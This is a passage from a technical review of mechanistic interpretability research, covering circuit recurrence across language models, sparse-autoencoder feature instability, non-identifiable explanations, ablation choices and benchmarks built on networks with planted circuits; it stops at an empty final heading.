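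The circuits differed in some ways. The 160-million-parameter model had no Duplicate Token Heads, while the larger ones did. Copy suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat a word it is about to predict, had opposite effects on the task in GPT-2 Small and Pythia. In GPT-2 Small, these are the Negative Name Mover Heads, and they hurt performance. In Pythia, they help by making the wrong name less likely. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, so a list of 26 heads would not apply to them even if the three-step algorithm did.

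This is good evidence that the algorithm recurs within one family of models, but the method favoured that conclusion because Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if it passed a test for one of the expected roles. They were checking for a known algorithm, not searching for alternatives. Where the described components account for 50% of the effect, components outside the description account for the other half. The models share an architecture and training data, and the tasks are easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show a different pattern.

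### Individual neurons and other model families

Agreement is much lower for single neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium trained from different seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens. To remove the part of the match that any set of directions would give, they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons together. Averaged over the other four models, this difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia 160M and about 4% in GPT-2 Small.

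The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, but it would have to be far lower for most neurons to count as universal. The neurons that recurred were usually easy to interpret. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, and another was active on medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up on five GPT-2 models, reports that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints and that ablating them made the models' predictions worse.

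These low figures are compatible with the results on circuits, because two networks can hold the same information but spread it over their neurons differently. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) found that an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) could carry features from one language model to another of a different size. The paper concludes that small and large models represent text in highly similar ways.

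Three studies from 2026 compared models that differ in more than seed or size. *Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by the similarity of their circuits and found nearly the same groups in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M. For example, number comparison tasks formed one group and fact recall tasks another. But the components shared by many tasks were in early layers of GPT-2 and in middle to late layers of Pythia.

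*What, Where, and How* (2026) found a similar split in two models trained on code. The models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but differed in where they processed those concepts and how the circuits built up over layers. Because the study compared only two models, it could not show whether architecture, training data or starting weights caused the difference.

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) compared the largest model in these comparisons, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their circuits had an overlap of 0.82 for modular arithmetic and 0.74 for factual questions. Between GPT-2 and Pythia, the overlaps were 0.71 and 0.54. These numbers are surprisingly high, given that Rai and colleagues found an overlap of only 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same prompts in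 a single model. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction* paired features across models by how strongly their activity correlated, which may make circuits look more alike. Applying the same procedure to two unrelated circuits would show how much overlap the pairing produces.

### Why induction heads recur

Induction heads are the strongest case for a general mechanism. Suppose "Mary Jones" appears in a text, and "Mary" appears again later. A previous-token head has marked "Jones" as the word that followed "Mary". At the second "Mary", the induction head attends to the marked word, "Jones", and makes it more likely as the next word.

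Trott argues that induction heads match across models in four of his five ways. Models of many sizes have them, they develop along similar paths, they work with previous-token heads, and they tend to sit at similar relative depths. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, also found induction heads mostly in the early to middle layers of 12 models. The link to previous-token heads is weaker evidence than the rest because the mechanism is partly defined by it. Muşat and colleagues' work on weights may show the fifth kind of match, though their theory covers a simplified transformer and a minimal task.

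Trott attributes this generality to the fact that induction heads work on tokens, the units the model has to predict. Text often repeats itself, so copying whatever followed the same token earlier is useful to almost any language model. "Indirect object", by contrast, is a category from human grammar, and nothing in training requires a model to have a separate mechanism for it.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested when this reasoning holds. They trained small GPT-2 models under different conditions and added data from Pythia models of up to 7 billion parameters. The number of training tokens seen before induction heads began to form, N, closely followed

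N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of text sequences in each training update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference.

For Pythia, whose updates each contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 820 million tokens. For updates of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, it gives about 46 million. The familiar figure of two billion tokens, which refers to a slightly later stage of the rise, therefore depends partly on how developers trained the models. All the Pythia models use the same update size, so the similar timing across them cannot show that the rise would occur at the same point in other model families.

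Induction heads also fail to form under some conditions. They did not appear when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer. They also never formed in artificial text where a repeated token had only a 10% chance of being followed by the same token as before, however often tokens repeated. The mechanism generalises across models trained on long stretches of ordinary text because it helps them predict that text.

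By the same reasoning, a mechanism is less likely to recur if it is seldom useful on the training data or if several solutions work equally well. Even small networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. A circuit for refusing harmful requests should be less likely to recur than one for copying repeated words, because refusal depends on how a company fine-tuned its chatbot. No study described here tests this prediction directly.

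Finding the same component in many models does not show what it contributes to their behaviour. Earlier work credited induction heads with most of in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt attribute learning from a few examples mainly to function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. In seven of the 12 models they studied, none of the top induction heads were also top function vector heads.

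### Retraining the SAE on the same model

Researchers can retrain an SAE while keeping the model fixed, so any difference between the results comes from the SAE.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, making the matches as close as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. In Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were much larger. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

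Many unshared features still had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for accuracy. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if in at most 5%. The results depended on how the SAE limits the number of active features. A ReLU SAE penalises activity, a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature.

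| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the average TopK feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, well above Paulo and Belrose's 42%. But they used smaller SAEs on a different model and compared only decoder directions. More training made features more stable up to a point, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

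Removing the unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments.

As a group, however, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise. Suppose activations on some topic vary along three perpendicular directions. One SAE might learn those three, and another a feature that mixes them equally. The mixed feature has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, to each of the three, so it fails the 0.7 threshold even though it lies in the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, but caution that it may not explain every unstable feature.

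Stability also distinguished trained networks from random ones, which label scores had failed to do. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

Better training choices can make SAEs more consistent across training runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features in TopK SAEs, and want researchers to report such figures routinely (*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*).

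### SAEs of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They looked for features in each larger SAE that had no counterpart in a smaller one.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had a similarity of 0.7 or less to every feature in the smallest. One of these was active on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had similarities of around 0.3. Bussmann and Leask gave a general figure of 35% in an earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, and Lin and Liu cite the result as about a third. The share depends on the threshold, which the post describes as somewhat arbitrary.

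The researchers checked the threshold by adding each feature of the larger SAE to the smaller one. Of the 657 features without a counterpart, 628 improved the reconstruction. Of the other 879, 598 made it worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information. Differences between seeds cannot explain the missing features, since 94% of features had a counterpart when two SAEs were the same size.

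Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training rewards having fewer active features, so it favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features.

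To look for features that combine simpler ones, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the feature directions of a large SAE. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. In a test with five options, a language model used descriptions of the parts to pick the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so many features do not break down cleanly.

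### Whether a feature is a unit of the model

Lin and Liu go too far in concluding that, if there is no single correct set of features, researchers cannot justify attributing behaviour to individual ones. If adding a coffee direction to the activations makes the model write about coffee, the direction has that effect whether or not another SAE contains it. However, the experiment cannot show that the model itself divides its activations into a coffee direction and others like it.

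A feature that reappears across seeds is a better candidate for a unit of analysis, but it may still be a combination of smaller features. Leask and colleagues' SAEs agreed closely when they were the same size, yet their features could still be decomposed into smaller ones. If training consistently favours a combined "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square", the combined feature will appear in every run.

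The instability matters most for claims that a model lacks a feature. Paulo and Belrose describe a hope that researchers could list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie. An SAE might have no feature for deception only because of its seed or size. Searching SAEs with other seeds and sizes would reduce the risk of missing one, but none of these studies found a size at which the list is complete.

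## Why several explanations can fit the same network

When two SAEs or two circuit searches disagree, more data may resolve the disagreement. It can't if the rival explanations predict the same results for every kind of test the researchers have run. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence rules out every incompatible alternative.

### Two paths that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of an explanation that is not identifiable. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, each copy it. The network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Its output therefore always equals its input, and would even without one of the units.

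Suppose researchers test circuits by setting every unit outside the circuit to zero:

| Test | Full network | Circuit with only A | Circuit with only B | Empty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 0, with A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, with B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the two ordinary inputs, each one-unit circuit matches the full network, so both circuits are perfectly faithful. Both are minimal, because removing the unit leaves the empty circuit, which gets input 1 wrong. One researcher could publish A as the mechanism and another could publish B, and their scores would be equally good. A circuit containing both units is faithful too, but a researcher who prefers smaller circuits would reject it.

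The last two rows show the redundancy. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 is a form of activation patching, because 1 is the value A takes on the other input. The full network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Patching B rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units passes all four tests.

Wang and colleagues' completeness check would also have revealed the problem, because removing A disables the A-only circuit but not the full network.

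### Questions, allowed explanations and errors

*Dead Salmons* generalises from this example. It defines an interpretability task by a set of questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. Each question has a weight, and the score of an explanation e is its weighted average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here D is the error measure. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences the researchers have decided not to count.

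In the two-unit network, three circuits tie at L = 0 when researchers test only the network's normal output. Suppose they also test its output with A set to 1 and with B set to 1, giving the three tests equal weight, and that the two inputs are equally common. The circuit with only A is wrong on one of the three tests, and only when the input is 0, so its error is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The circuit with only B also scores 1/6, and the circuit with both units scores 0. The added tests make the task identifiable, which running the original test on more inputs could not have done.

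Existing measures fit this scheme. For a probe, the question is which label goes with an activation, and the allowed explanations might be all linear classifiers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) tests whether a network follows a proposed high-level algorithm. Researchers patch the activations that supposedly hold one of the algorithm's variables, and IIA is the share of patches after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction, or 1 − L in the notation above.

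Researchers can still choose questions that favour their explanation, but the framework makes that choice visible. If at least one allowed explanation answers every question perfectly, asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation more certain, because the number of perfect explanations either stays the same or grows.

Several explanations can fit the same network for two reasons. Underspecification means the class of allowed explanations is so large that many of its members fit the same data. For example, Hewitt and Liang's probe with 1,000 hidden units could have reached its score by using grammatical information or by memorising words. The remedy is to restrict the class, for instance by using a smaller probe. Overdetermination means the network itself has several pathways, each enough to produce the behaviour. Restricting the class does not help in this case, as the minimal circuits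 A and B show. The remedy is to run more tests, usually by intervening on individual components.

This remedy is harder to apply in a large network because redundant pathways may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

The two-unit network is ambiguous by design. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same ambiguity in trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

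Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

The researchers first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step consistent with its activations. The average circuit had 536 such interpretations, for a total of 45,543. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate steps. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

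Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The true numbers are higher, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

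Some of these explanations differ only slightly. For one network, the researchers list a formula that amounts to "at least one, and not both" and another that amounts to "not (both or neither)". The two formulas use the same distinctions in the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as true. Other explanations differ more substantially, because either of two neurons in the same network could be the one that computes "at least one".

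XOR is also an easy test for an explanation to pass, since it has only four possible inputs and a one-digit answer. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, though adding functions beyond four did not reduce it significantly. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Language models are far larger, which should add explanations, but they also handle far more varied inputs, which should rule some out. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

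### How the choice of ablation changes the answer

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can check how much a circuit's score depends on the test. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation test as a combination of six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to insert, and whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions. Each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed used a different combination.

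Miller and colleagues then rescored the indirect object circuit. The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads at specific positions. Ablating individual connections gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the test also distinguished between positions. This result is awkward because they think this version of the test best represents the original hypothesis. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower again when they ablated at every position.

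The order of the calculation also affects the score. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. If the researchers average the logit differences first, both averages are 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100%. If they calculate a percentage for each prompt first, they get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives their circuit a substantially higher score. Its scores on a few individual prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent.

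Some of the differences arise because the task a circuit must perform depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. At each position in a text, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which does not vary between texts. The connection seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it.

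Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods on this transformer, and all three had appeared to miss part of the correct circuit. The methods used or approximated resample ablation, but the supposedly correct circuit contained the connections needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead compared the results with the connections needed under resample ablation, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

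In the indirect object task, the choice of ablation determines whether the circuit has to explain why the model outputs a name at all. It does under zero ablation, but not under mean ablation over similar sentences, which preserves the information that a name comes next. Two circuits found with different ablations can therefore both be correct, because they explain different aspects of the model's behaviour.

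### Compensation and dormant paths

Interventions can reveal redundancy, but they can also put a network into states it does not normally reach. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might therefore encourage backups. The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small are a similar case.

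A compensating layer changes its behaviour after the ablation, unlike the redundant unit B in the two-unit network, which does the same thing whether or not A is present. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, and ablating it makes a later layer add an extra 1.5. The logit falls by only 0.5, so a researcher might leave an important layer out of the circuit.

Patching can cause the opposite mistake of crediting a part that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units hold x, 0 and x. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, so it always equals x. Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while unit 2 is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0.

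Suppose researchers patch a single direction, an equal mixture of units 1 and 2. They run the network on input 1 and patch in the direction's value from a run on input 5. Along this direction, the two runs differ only because of unit 1, but the patch changes both units by the same amount. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched direction therefore appears to hold the network's input, although the signal normally travels through unit 3.

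Ablating the direction would seem to confirm the mistaken explanation, because setting the activation along it to zero makes the output 0 for every input. Deleting units 1 and 2 would show that the explanation is wrong, because the output would not change.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The S-Inhibition Heads signal which of the two name positions later heads should avoid. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the direction that carries this signal. DAS trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in the output. They searched the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had not found important. They patched between sentences with the two names in opposite orders, which should push the model towards the wrong name.

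The table shows the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of 100% removes the model's preference for the right name, and a negative number means the preference grew.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

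In the MLP layer, most of the effect of patching the direction disappeared when the researchers removed its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output. Patching the whole layer did not push the model towards the wrong name at all. For the direction in the residual stream, the researchers counted as disconnected the part that does not affect where the Name Mover Heads attend. This direction passed both checks, so patching a direction is not inherently misleading.

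Makelov and colleagues found that the misleading direction still worked on new names, objects, places and templates, so it was not a product of overfitting to particular sentences. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. An intervention can therefore work reliably on new sentences without showing how the model normally does the task.

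### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

DAS considers only linear directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens without that limit in causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In the indirect object task, one variable might record whether the repeated name came first or second. The linear maps in the paper's experiments can only rotate or reflect the activations before reading off the variable, while non-linear maps can rearrange them in more complicated ways, as long as the process is reversible.

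Sutter and colleagues proved that, if there is no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network loses no information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
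- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because the map can in effect carry out the algorithm itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute what the algorithm would output after a patch. It can then supply an activation that makes the network produce that output, since at least one activation leads to each output.

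The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second. The third can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly all outputs.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it by training on a limited dataset. The researchers therefore trained non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. For a simple indirect object algorithm, they reached 100% IIA on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task.

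IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, so the maps had not learned a general rule. On a different task, comparing vectors, the IIA for one algorithm stayed near 50% whichever map the researchers used. They suspect their non-linear map was too small.

One response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training, while the most complex maps scored almost perfectly from the start. But if a network stores some information non-linearly, a linear map may miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and compare the problem to the older debate about the size of probes. Requiring maps to work on new names would rule out those that memorise names, but Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction passed that kind of test.

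### What attribution scores leave open

Conversely, one explanation can fit models that behave differently. Feature attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. According to *Dead Salmons*, a 2024 result by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that no such method can satisfy a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of models.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline, such as a blank image. Linearity means the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring some aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether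 slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

Suppose a model has one input feature, and it outputs 10 when the feature is 5 and 0 when the feature is at its baseline of 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 10, whether the output is rising, flat or falling as the feature passes 5.

Attribution scores may still be useful for some purposes or models under the theorem. In this example, a researcher could answer the question by running the model at 5 and 5.1.

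### Two accounts of how networks combine permutations

Lan and colleagues' main example is a set of contradictory papers about networks trained on group operations. One such operation combines two shuffles of five cards into a single shuffle with the same effect. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the network has to output the result for any pair.

Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) concluded that the networks narrow down the answer using cosets, which are sets such as "all 24 shuffles that move the first card to third place". Both teams supported their accounts with experiments on trained networks.

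The mathematics helps to explain how both accounts could find support. A shuffle can be written as a matrix of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in the first column and third row if the first card moves to third place. The shuffles that make this move form a coset. A neuron that detects this coset therefore also tracks one entry of the matrix, so evidence about what the neuron responds to can fit either account.

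In the third paper, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025) re-examined such networks, found both accounts partly right, and described structure that the earlier papers had missed. They also introduced a stricter test by turning explanations into proofs of a network's minimum accuracy. An explanation that captures how the weights produce the answers should make such a proof possible without checking every pair of shuffles. Their explanation gave useful guarantees for many of the networks, while the earlier explanations alone did not.

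### Whether there has to be one explanation

Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can identify it. The results above do not refute this. In the two-unit network, two patches are enough to establish that both units carry the input. But realists who claim to have found *the* mechanism depend on identifiability more than anyone else, because they need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

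Such evidence may not always exist. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Makelov and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in their three-unit network, where rotating the axes used to describe the hidden units makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, which is a reason to keep the usual description.

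Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. This can reduce underspecification, but it does not always leave only one explanation. In the two-unit network, the circuits with only A and only B are mirror images, so any rule that treats the units alike rates them equally. A preference for fewer units also excludes the circuit that contains the whole mechanism. In the XOR experiments, many incompatible explanations remained after the researchers took simplicity into account. Méloux and colleagues question whether one extra neuron is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. People who rely on simplicity need evidence that training tends to produce the simpler mechanism, because a simpler explanation is easier to understand whether or not it is correct.

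Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues partly on these grounds, arguing that the directions DAS finds still let researchers predict and control a model. This is a good defence if the goal is to steer the model, but not for every use. In the three-unit network, an engineer could use the misleading direction to produce any output, but deleting units 1 and 2 would not stop the network from passing on its input.

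Pragmatists therefore need evidence that an explanation is useful for each intended purpose, on the kinds of input where people will rely on it. *Dead Salmons*, which favours the pragmatic view, adds that tests of usefulness still need a baseline, such as a random network, because an explanation can appear useful for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

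## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

When two rival explanations score well on faithfulness or IIA, the scores cannot show which one is right. Researchers can find out by checking the explanations against the network's mechanism if they already know it, usually because they built it into the network.

The published indirect object circuit is a poor substitute for this kind of ground truth. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, patched GPT-2 Small's components one at a time on 10,000 prompts and found that some components outside the circuit affected the answer more than some inside it. If a search method returns one of those outside components, nobody can tell whether the method is wrong or the published circuit is incomplete.

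### Counting correct and incorrect connections

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, treated circuit search as a classification problem, in which a method decides whether each connection belongs to the circuit. Suppose a small network has ten connections, four of which form the known circuit, and a method returns five connections, three of which are right. Its precision, the share of returned connections that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60. Its recall, the share of the circuit that it found, is 3/4 = 0.75. Returning all ten connections would give perfect recall, but precision would fall to 0.40.

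Both figures depend on how many connections the method returns. Most methods give every connection a score and leave the researcher to choose a cut-off. Suppose the method ranks the four circuit connections first, second, fourth and eighth among the ten. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall at every cut-off against the false positive rate, which is the share of the six wrong connections that the method returns. The area under the curve is the AUROC score already described for probes. Here it is the chance that a random circuit connection ranks above a random wrong one. The circuit connection ranks higher in 19 of the 4 × 6 = 24 possible pairs, so the area is 0.79.

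A method can have a high ROC area but poor precision because most circuits are a tiny part of the network. Conmy and colleagues' method kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's 32,000 connections for one task. Suppose a circuit has 20 of a network's 1,000 connections, and a method ranks all 20 among its top 60. Its ROC area is at least 0.95, but 40 of those 60 connections are outside the circuit.

### Compiling a program into a network

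The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to generate its weights from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Miller and colleagues' tiny transformer, which outputs the proportion of "x" characters so far, was compiled from a RASP program that marks each character with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 if not, then averages the marks up to the current position.

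Tracr first builds a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It turns operations on a single position, such as marking an "x", into MLP layers, and operations that combine positions, such as averaging, into attention heads. It then arranges these parts in layers so that each step comes after the steps it depends on, gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and writes out the weights. The network for the "x" program has a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running proportion.

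Conmy and colleagues tested their search method, ACDC, on this network and another compiled one. ACDC works backwards from the output, replacing the activation at each connection with one from an altered prompt and dropping the connection if the output barely changes. It did poorly with these activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when the researchers used zeros instead. This fits Miller and colleagues' point that the answer key has to match the type of ablation.

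Compiled networks can also be too easy as tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an area under the ROC curve of 1.0 on all four of its compiled tasks, so those tasks cannot distinguish its method from a better one. Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and no two variables share a dimension, whereas ordinary training produces much messier networks.

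Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original network recorded each number's destination by putting a 1 in one of several slots, while the compressed network seemed to store the destination as a single quantity. Training had changed the mechanism, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

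### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues addressed this problem by training networks to reproduce the mechanism as well as the answers. They start with a compiled network and a new transformer that has more attention heads. They assign each working component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of the new one, and the new network's remaining components are supposed to stay idle. Each round of training uses two inputs. Suppose these are "xaca" and "xxca", and the task is to give the proportion of "x" at the last position, so the right answers are 0.25 and 0.5. The round has three steps:

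1. Interchange: run both networks on "xaca", but patch the component that marks each "x" with its activation on "xxca". The compiled network now outputs 0.5, and the training penalises the new network for any other answer.
2. Strictness: run the new network on "xaca" again, this time patching an idle component with its activation on "xxca". The answer should still be 0.25, and the training penalises any change.
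3. Behaviour: run the new network on "xaca" without a patch, and penalise any error.

Gupta and colleagues found that an earlier training method, which lacked the strictness step, produced networks in which supposedly idle components affected the output. They trained 16 main networks with this step until the networks passed every interchange and strictness check on a validation set. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 from programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect object circuit.

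These networks resemble ordinary ones more than compiled networks do. Their weights are distributed much more like those of a network trained only to get the right answers. When ACDC chose which components to ablate, these networks' accuracy also correlated more strongly with that of ordinary networks (0.80, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks).

The planted circuits are still imperfect as ground truth. Patching a single idle component almost never changed the answer, but mean-ablating all the idle components together often did. Fourteen of the 16 networks sort inputs into categories, and their accuracy after this ablation ranged from 63% to 100%. The network that computes the proportion of "x" almost never came within 0.05 of its original output, though it came within 0.25 on 84% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating so many components at once can push a network into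 unfamiliar states. Alternatively, idle components may back each other up, like the redundant units in the two-unit network. The original strictness step could not have detected such backups because it patched one idle component at a time. To discourage them, the researchers patched a random selection of idle components together in the networks they added later.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare five search methods. ACDC and EAP-IG, the gradient method from Rai and colleagues' experiments, did best, with no significant difference between them. ACDC clearly outperformed node-level subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep, although earlier tests that relied largely on published circuits had not shown a clear difference between the two. The simplest gradient method, EAP, came last. A score picked at random from ACDC's results is higher than one picked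 at random from EAP's about 91% of the time. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but a comparison on 16 networks could easily miss a real difference.

### What a score on a planted circuit is worth

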